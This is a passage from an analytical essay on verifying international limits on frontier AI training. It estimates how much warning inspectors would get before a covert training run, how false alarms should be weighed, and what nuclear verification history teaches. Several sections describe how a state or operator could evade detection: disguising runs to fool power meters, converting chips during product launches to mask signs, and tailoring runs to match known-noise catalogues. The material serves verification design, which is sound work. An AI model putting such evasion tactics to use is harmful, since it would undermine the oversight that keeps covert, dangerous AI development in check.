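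The state gives almost no warning of the shorter run, and 300,000 chips is a modest assumption. Epoch AI has estimated that a US national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, including hardware it would still have to buy. Running at 40% of peak, that hardware would finish 10²⁷ operations in about 26 hours if it could be made to work as one machine.

Of the factors that determine how much warning a sign gives, the time needed to confirm it is the easiest for an agreement to change. If inspectors could confirm an early sign in 10 days instead of 30, the warning for the company that already trains models would rise from 6 days to 26. If a state kept inspectors waiting at the gate for three weeks, its late signs would give no warning instead of two days.

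The late-sign figures also assume that inspectors can trust the chip readings. The detectors react within seconds or minutes, so nearly all of the seven days is for ruling out faults and visiting the site. An outsider with only a utility's meter readings might never confirm a conversion if the chips had been just as busy serving customers.

Building a secret new data centre would give much more warning than converting an existing one. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. In the example, the company that already trains models takes 43 days from decision to finished model. According to the same paper, four months would be a fairly short notice period for leaving a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. A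 state that gave even that much notice would be more predictable than one that quietly converted a site.

Preparation could take longer than the table assumes because the formula covers only the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. An operator that wanted a model better than any in service would have nobody to copy, so it would have to run more experiments in secret, and each would give observers another chance to notice.

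### What hiding costs in time

The simplest way to make a conversion less visible is to convert fewer chips. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the run would draw about 10 megawatts instead of 100, and customers or researchers would lose a tenth as much capacity. But the run would take ten times as long.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
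|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 290 days |
| 30,000 | 30 megawatts | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | 8 years |
| 4,000 | 4 megawatts | 2 years | 20 years |

Whether the operator benefits from using fewer chips for longer depends on how the chance of discovery varies with the number of chips. Every row has the same number of chip-days, so if each chip had the same small chance of giving the run away each day, the total risk would also be the same, and the operator would gain nothing by going slowly.

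A covert run that uses fewer chips over a longer time is harder to detect by signs that are noticeable only above a certain size. A 10-megawatt change may be lost in the daily variation of a large campus's power use, and an audit with a 6% margin of error may miss 10,000 diverted chips in a fleet of 200,000 but not 100,000.

Using fewer chips for longer hurts the operator when the risk of exposure depends on the run's length rather than its size. A run on 10,000 chips still needs engineers on call, and any of them could reveal it in any month. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone does, the chance is about 10% over 29 days and 63% over 290. Inspectors who visit at random times also get ten times as many chances to arrive during the longer run.

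Rahman describes the same tension for runs spread over many small sites. Whistleblower programmes and intelligence work are more effective against long runs, but short runs need more hardware and are more conspicuous. He expects some cheats, including those seeking the most capable models, to choose long runs.

There is a limit to their patience, because a later run with better chips, better methods and more money will eventually overtake one that started too early. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

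longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>H</sub>, *g*<sub>S</sub> and *g*<sub>I</sub> are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates the answer is about 4.5 months. If a treaty slowed hardware progress to 6% a year, software to 50% and spending to 3%, the answer would be about two years.

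Combining this with the run-length formula gives the smallest useful conversion. To finish a run in two years, an operator would need at least 3,900 H100-equivalents for 10²⁶ operations and 39,000 for 10²⁷. At today's pace of progress, it would need about 21,000 and 210,000. Small, slow conversions that would be pointless now therefore become worthwhile under a treaty that slows progress. Inspectors would have more time to find these conversions, but the smaller size would make them harder to spot.

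Disguising the 29-day run would also lengthen it to between 56 and 106 days, given the extra computing that Kimpson and colleagues needed to fool a facility's power meter.

### When the run gets short

All of this assumes that a dangerous model needs a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that to become less true, because better algorithms will probably allow dangerous runs with less and less computing power. They also expect much of the danger to come from further training of existing models, or from running them.

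This greatly shortens the warning time. After three years at the threefold yearly rate of progress, 100,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation training run in about 26 hours. At the tenfold rate that IFP considers possible, they would need 42 minutes.

Starting from an existing model has a similar effect and doesn't require waiting for better methods. Beam's reinforcement learning occupied about 24,000 H100-equivalents for four weeks. If the work could be spread evenly over 100,000, it would take about a week. In the table above, late signs take eight days to appear and be confirmed, so the operator would finish about a day before the observer confirmed them.

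An operator might not be able to divide the work so evenly, since each round of reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to finish its attempts. A short run may also produce only a slightly better model. Still, it would be unwise to rely on either limitation. The most helpful measures against runs of a few days take effect before the run, such as limiting the links between racks so that 100,000 chips cannot train together.

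### Time to respond

A warning is useful only if the other side can do something before the run ends. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries that both pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect it and restart its own programme before the follower draws level. The condition is that

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time

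unless the agreed pause ends first. In the model, catch-up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause. That is twice the original lead, because the follower had been getting about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and a leader that has stopped has fewer new ones to copy.

The catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, even while both sides comply, because both keep adding chips and their computing capacity doubles every six months. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An inspectorate that took ten months to find a violation would therefore be quick enough for one that began on the first day of the pause, but not for one that began a year later.

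Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter a cheat. A state that is caught loses its advantage and faces an open race, so even an uncertain chance of detection can deter it. On the model's assumptions, a 32% chance of detection within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating no better than complying. At that rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so governments that want to prevent the forbidden model, not just make it unattractive, would need far more monitoring. Under the model's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and no evidence guides the values the model assumes each country puts on survival and control.

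The same growth directly shortens the calculated run length. An operator whose 100,000 chips became 400,000 after a year would finish 10²⁶ operations in a week. Limiting chips as well as training would prevent this, but it would also hold back the commercial growth that a cap on training was meant to spare.

### Comparison with nuclear breakout time

Nuclear negotiators had to answer a similar question about uranium. Breakout time is how long a state would need, using its existing stock and centrifuges, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, usually taken to be 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb itself, which takes longer.

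Breakout time is calculated the same way as the time to finish a training run, by dividing the remaining work by the number of machines and the output of each. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers acted on all three. It cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 older models, limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235, far below weapons grade. The United States aimed to lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years, so that inspectors would have time to find a violation and governments would have time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

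Aiming for a year of warning would be much more restrictive for AI. An H100 running at 40% of peak performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so for a run of 10²⁶ operations to take that long, operators would have to be unable to put more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents on one job. Beam's developers used about 14,000. For 10²⁷ operations, the limit would be 79,000. Governments could keep larger commercial sites open only if the links between groups of chips were too slow for training.

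*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training runs, compares AI chips to centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Under this design, inspectors would examine records from a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden run in the past few months. That would have suited runs that took months, but a 29-day run could start and finish between two inspections.

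Someone who starts a covert run from a good existing model has already done much of the work, as has a state that starts a weapons programme with low-enriched uranium. More than half the work of reaching weapons grade goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, which is why the 2015 deal limited Iran's stock. Iran could ship most of its uranium abroad and inspectors could weigh the rest, but a state that handed over a model's weights could keep a copy. Shavit points out that anyone holding the weights of a forbidden model can copy them undetectably, so finding the run after it has finished may not undo the damage.

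The other differences also make the AI inspector's job harder. The computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. A half-finished enrichment campaign gives a state no weapon, but a training run saves usable copies of the model along the way, each somewhat better than the last. No fixed amount of computing corresponds to the 25 kilograms used for uranium, so a government would have to choose which run it was trying to catch.

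### Estimates for hidden projects

The AI Futures Project's Covert Project Supplement gives the most detailed estimates of how far a covert AI project could get. It accompanies *AI 2040*, the group's 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. The estimates cover chips that a state hides from inspectors, not chips at sites they already know about.

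According to the supplement, a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% range and assumes the United States also acts competently. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

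*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two states could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than the top human experts in every field before 2040 without being detected. It thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

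The AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade covers a whole research programme, with its experiments and successive generations of models, against rivals who had about 200 times as much computing for research before the deal. One large training run would be only a step in that programme and would take much less time. By the run-length formula, 500,000 chips at 40% of peak would perform 10²⁷ operations in 58 days.

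Its estimates do not apply to a conversion, because they assume that inspectors would catch any misuse of the declared chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the monitoring failed, a state could use far more than 1.5% of the world's chips. Converting a tenth of the 200 million chips would give it 40 times as many as the hidden project in the scenario.

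Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the scenario would leave less time to respond as the years pass. The deal pauses software progress but lets computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up AI-driven research about fivefold. If AI systems improving their successors would have needed a year to reach superintelligence with the chips of 2030, they would need about two weeks with those of 2033, and perhaps a day by 2040. A detection delay of several days could then be too long. To address this, the scenario has each side place its data centres where the other could destroy them, but Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other side's data centres quickly, or at all, when it would lose its own too.

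Forethought leans towards having states stop adding chips and let software improve slowly, at least at first. That would give observers more time to notice a conversion. It would also help hidden projects, since better algorithms leak to them much more easily than chips do.

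## Combining the signs and judging false alarms

Confirming a warning sign is slow mainly because an observer has to rule out innocent causes. Most alarms would come from sites that aren't hiding a training run, because there are many more of them than sites that are.

### Why most alarms would be false

Rahman and Tajdari's chip detector flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work. If inspectors ran it once at each of 1,000 sites, one of which was cheating, it would almost certainly flag the cheating site, but also about 31 of the 999 honest ones. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

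In the researchers' test, 97.4% of the alarms were correct because well over half of the runs were training. An alarm is much weaker evidence of training where training is rare.

A likelihood ratio makes it easy to add further signs. It is the chance of seeing a sign at a converted site divided by the chance of seeing it at an honest one, and

odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio

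The detector's likelihood ratio is 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 999 and become 32 to 999, which is the same 3% probability. Suppose customers of the flagged site also lose capacity, and that this happens at 60% of converted sites and 3% of honest ones. That sign has a likelihood ratio of 20. If it is independent of the first, the odds rise to about 650 to 999, or 39%. A third independent sign with a ratio of 20 would raise the probability to 93%.

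The answer depends heavily on how common cheating is to begin with:

| Share of sites that are cheating | Probability of cheating after the detector's alarm | After a second, independent sign with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and rival governments would probably choose different ones, so they could agree on every reading and still disagree about whether a site was cheating.

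The absence of an alarm is also evidence against cheating, but its strength depends on how well the cheat disguises the training. If the detector catches 98.9% of training, the absence of an alarm lowers the odds of cheating by a factor of about 88. For the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of the time, it lowers the odds by less than half.

These calculations treat a whole site as a single 30-second recording, so they illustrate the reasoning more than they predict results.

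### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, and many would not be. For example, a company that launches a new product may move chips and engineers to it and ration its other customers for a few weeks. The launch would also change the site's power draw, and the chip detector may misfire because it has no examples of the new work.

The relevant likelihood ratio for the second sign is therefore the one among sites that have already shown the first. In the example with one cheat in 1,000 sites, suppose some of the detector's false alarms come from launches that also take capacity from customers, and that in the rest, customers lose capacity by chance 3% of the time.

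| Share of false alarms that come from launches | Real likelihood ratio of the second sign | Probability of cheating after both signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 39% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 20% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 13% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 4% |

In the last row, the second sign adds almost no evidence. An observer can make it much more useful by checking whether there was a launch. If there was no launch, the two signs together would put the probability at about 56%, because that rules out half of the innocent explanations. But an operator who understood this would convert chips during a launch.

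Observers could also count one fact several times. Power use and heat output give much the same information, so matching readings from a utility meter and a thermal satellite should count as one sign. A network log or a conversation with an engineer would add more information. An industry-wide chip shortage can mislead in a similar way, by producing the same signs at many operators at once.

*INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a monitoring system for large computing clusters in which different kinds of check can clear an alarm. When a new job took a machine from about 690 watts to bursts near 915, it triggered the system's first stage. The second stage found that the job was behaving normally and the third found nothing physically odd, so the system sent no alert. When the researchers added 130 watts to an idle machine to which the scheduler had assigned no work, the system raised a critical alert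 that lasted exactly as long as the fault. Inspectors could use the same method, but the scheduler's records would come from the operator they suspected.

### Pooling thousands of alarms

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching a single chip do declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This figure is only illustrative because it is based on a single alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. Kimpson's recording of a chip serving customers is too short to rule out a rate of 630,000 an hour across a site of that size.

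Inspectors could not investigate every alarm at either rate, but they wouldn't need to, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. At 11,000 an hour, a site with no covert run would produce about 190 false alarms a minute. If false alarms on different chips were independent, the count would nearly always stay between about 150 and 230. A run on 6,144 chips, the number used to pretrain Beam, would add thousands. Inspectors could ignore single alarms and investigate only when the count jumped. However, a software update that reached every chip on the same morning might also make it jump.

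Inspectors can also pool readings over time. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter on a whole facility and scored its readings five minutes at a time, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest periods. A day contains 288 such periods, so inspectors who acted on any single flag would suspect an honest site on about 19 days out of 20.

The researchers combined the periods instead. They first found *p*, the share of honest periods that looked at least as much like training as the one in question. Then they gave the period a score of

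*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A period that looks more suspicious than 99% of honest ones has a *p* of 1% and scores 5, while a typical honest period scores about 0.7. The test multiplies the scores as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with a *p* of 1% are enough, which takes 25 minutes. The score averages 1 at an honest site, so the product there has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the inspector watches.

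In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms. Within a day, it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 580, so an alarm would raise the probability of a covert run from one in 1,000 to 37% with no other sign. Running the test longer would not have caught most of the runs it missed.

The product also tends to shrink at an honest site, by nearly a fifth per period, because a few rare high scores account for much of the average. After a quiet week it would be so close to zero that a new conversion would take a long time to push it past 1,000. Inspectors would have to restart the test regularly, and each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. If they restarted it daily at 1,000 sites, they could expect about one false alarm a day.

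The guarantee also assumes that a false alarm in one period doesn't make another more likely in the next. Kimpson and colleagues warn that at a real facility, false alarms could be correlated for weeks. Their detector looks for a regular rhythm in power use, which some permitted work also produces. A group of servers that only reads prompts can produce it under steady load, as can a large batch of routine model tests or the circuitry that manages a chip's power. If the rhythm from such a source lasted for weeks, pooling results across periods would make inspectors increasingly confident that covert training was taking place when it wasn't.

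Astronomers who search for gravitational waves also get false alarms, and they discard any signal that matches a catalogue of known instrument noise. Inspectors could compile a similar catalogue for each data centre, but they would need access to its hardware. An operator who knew what was in the catalogue could adjust a forbidden run to match one of the entries.

### Earthquakes and underground tests

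Negotiators faced a version of this problem in the early 1960s, because an underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have settled doubtful cases but also given the visitors a chance to spy. In Daley's view, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

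The dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections may have mattered less than the number of tremors that could have been tests. Suppose there were 70 in a year, one of which was a test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have had a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven a 10% chance. If seismologists could have ruled out 60 of the tremors, even three inspections would have had a 30% chance.

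Seismologists got much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, partly by measuring surface waves, which are weaker in explosions than in earthquakes of similar strength. The network built for the 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

In August 1997, American officials suspected that a tremor in Russia's far north was a nuclear test, partly because satellites had detected activity at the Novaya Zemlya test site around the same time. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and by November officials accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. The tremor and the activity at the site had seemed to confirm each other but were unrelated.

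Another dispute came from applying one country's baseline to the other. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists thought the administration had not allowed enough for the rock under the main Soviet site, which carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada and so makes an explosion look larger. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the two countries ratified the limit in 1990. A detector that inspectors had calibrated on their own chips could cause the same kind of dispute.

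In the newsletter article *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. They advise people working on AI to prepare the technical side early, even when an agreement looks unlikely, and to settle definitions, a task they call annoying and critical. They also propose an exchange between verification experts. An equivalent of the 1988 experiments would let each side run a known training job in the other's data centre and compare the readings before either had accused the other.

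### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

The agencies had reasons to start from a high base rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than the agencies had thought. That mistake made analysts quick to conclude that Iraq had another programme.

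The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mostly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. German intelligence passed it to American analysts in about a hundred reports, but because they all came from the same man, they deserved about as much weight as one report.

A baseline can also mislead if observers start watching more closely. Analysts noticed more activity by certain trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites and took it as a sign of production. A presidential commission found in 2005 that satellites had been photographing those sites more often. An observer of data centres could make the same mistake after buying more satellite images or fitting more meters, unless the baseline also records how closely the sites were being watched.

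Analysts tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi concealment. By that reasoning, both seeing a sign and not seeing it count as evidence of cheating, so no observation could clear the suspect. An honest AI operator would be in the same position if observers treated a smooth power load as proof of masking, even though utilities may require smooth loads.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no indication of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The inspectors were reaching the correct conclusion, but no agreement required the governments that doubted it to wait.

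### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm, such as a hash that fails to match, rarely shows what caused it. Researchers call this the attribution problem. Before the first alarm, the two sides have to agree on how to tell cheating from honest faults, because afterwards each will favour the rules that suit it.

Inspectors first need good baselines. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor flagged 0.1% of an idle chip's readings on one day and 9% the next. An inspectorate would need weeks of supervised recordings to learn how much an honest site varies, and would need new recordings when the operator installed new chips or served new models.

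Advance notice of changes lets inspectors rule out many innocent causes of an alarm. If one site in 1,000 were cheating and operators announced 80% of the changes that would otherwise set off false alarms, an alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's detector with no matching notice would be right about 14% of the time instead of 3%. Seeing the second sign as well would raise that to about 76%. A cheating operator could file a false notice, but inspectors could check its specific claims, and other staff might know they were untrue.

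The notice also has to reach the people watching the instruments. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message had not reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

If an alarm remains unexplained, inspectors can ask the operator about it. Kimpson notes that an operator may have a legitimate reason for departing from its declaration, such as an unintentional error. If honest operators could document the cause 95% of the time, and cheating operators could invent a convincing one 20% of the time, failing to explain would multiply the odds of cheating by 16. That would raise a 39% probability of cheating to 91%, while a good explanation would lower it to 12%.

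If inspectors worked inside the data centre, as AI Frontiers proposes, they could question staff and look at a suspicious rack the same day. They could rely less on any single sensor, and the operator would have less time to prepare a cover story.

Where there are no resident inspectors, an agreement can allow challenge inspections, which one state demands at short notice because it suspects another. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and the suspected state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to give it access to the site. That is long enough to stop a training job, so inspectors would depend on records that the operator could not alter in the meantime.

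Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that convention's council votes to stop it. The chemical weapons rule is better for inspecting a training run that may last only a month, because undecided governments do not block the inspection. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that the right to request one is of little use if a request looks like an accusation.

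Agreeing on consequences in advance can let countries judge an operator's conduct when the technical evidence is doubtful. Daley imagines a demanding arrangement in which the United States and China declare large training runs before they begin. A joint secretariat would compare chip records with inventories and request access when they did not match. The two countries would also agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow from it. If refusing access were itself a breach, as it is under nuclear safeguards, inspectors could easily show that an operator had refused them entry or had no records for 6,000 chips, even if they never proved what those chips were calculating in a certain week.

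### How sensitive the alarm should be

Making a detector more sensitive catches more conversions but also raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to want high sensitivity, and a cloud provider to want lower sensitivity to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

A detector that catches well-hidden training can also flag a lot of ordinary work. Kimpson tested two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp at their default settings. One, which had been trained on examples of disguised training, caught all three runs that mixed hidden training with serving on the same chip, but it also flagged every recording of a chip reading customers' prompts. The other flagged only 2.4% of that ordinary work but missed the best-hidden run completely.

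Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to act. If *M* is the cost of ignoring a real conversion, *F* is the cost of acting against an honest operator and *P* is the probability of cheating, acting is worthwhile when

*P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The probability needed to justify a response depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false. If ignoring a conversion would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary site visit, inspectors should visit whenever the probability of a conversion exceeds about 2%, so a single alarm at 3% is enough. A false public accusation does much more harm, since the accused state might leave the agreement. If that would be as bad as missing a conversion, the threshold is 50%, and even two independent signs at 39% fall short. Setting a low threshold for asking questions and a high one for making accusations would therefore resolve much of the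 disagreement about how sensitive the alarms should be.

The remaining dispute is over the size of *M*. Someone who thinks that one forbidden model could end in catastrophe may put it at 1,000 times the cost of a visit or more. At 1,000 times, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which every site in the example meets before any alarm. Panda and McKeon's first lesson is that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, though they accept that governments find this harder when the possible consequences are graver. People who worry about superintelligence can reply that the agreement exists because of the worst case.

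Their reply would be stronger if inspections had no drawbacks. Daley argues that each gain in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would make both problems worse, because inspectors could detect more cheating and learn more secrets from the same records. A very sensitive alarm would speed up this cycle, because each false alarm would start another argument about access.

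An agreement could make visits less contentious by making them routine. If inspectors visited 30 randomly chosen sites every month as well as those that raised alarms, a visit would give the host little reason to think it was under suspicion. The random visits would also let inspectors estimate how many conversions the alarms missed, which they could not do by visiting only sites that raised alarms.
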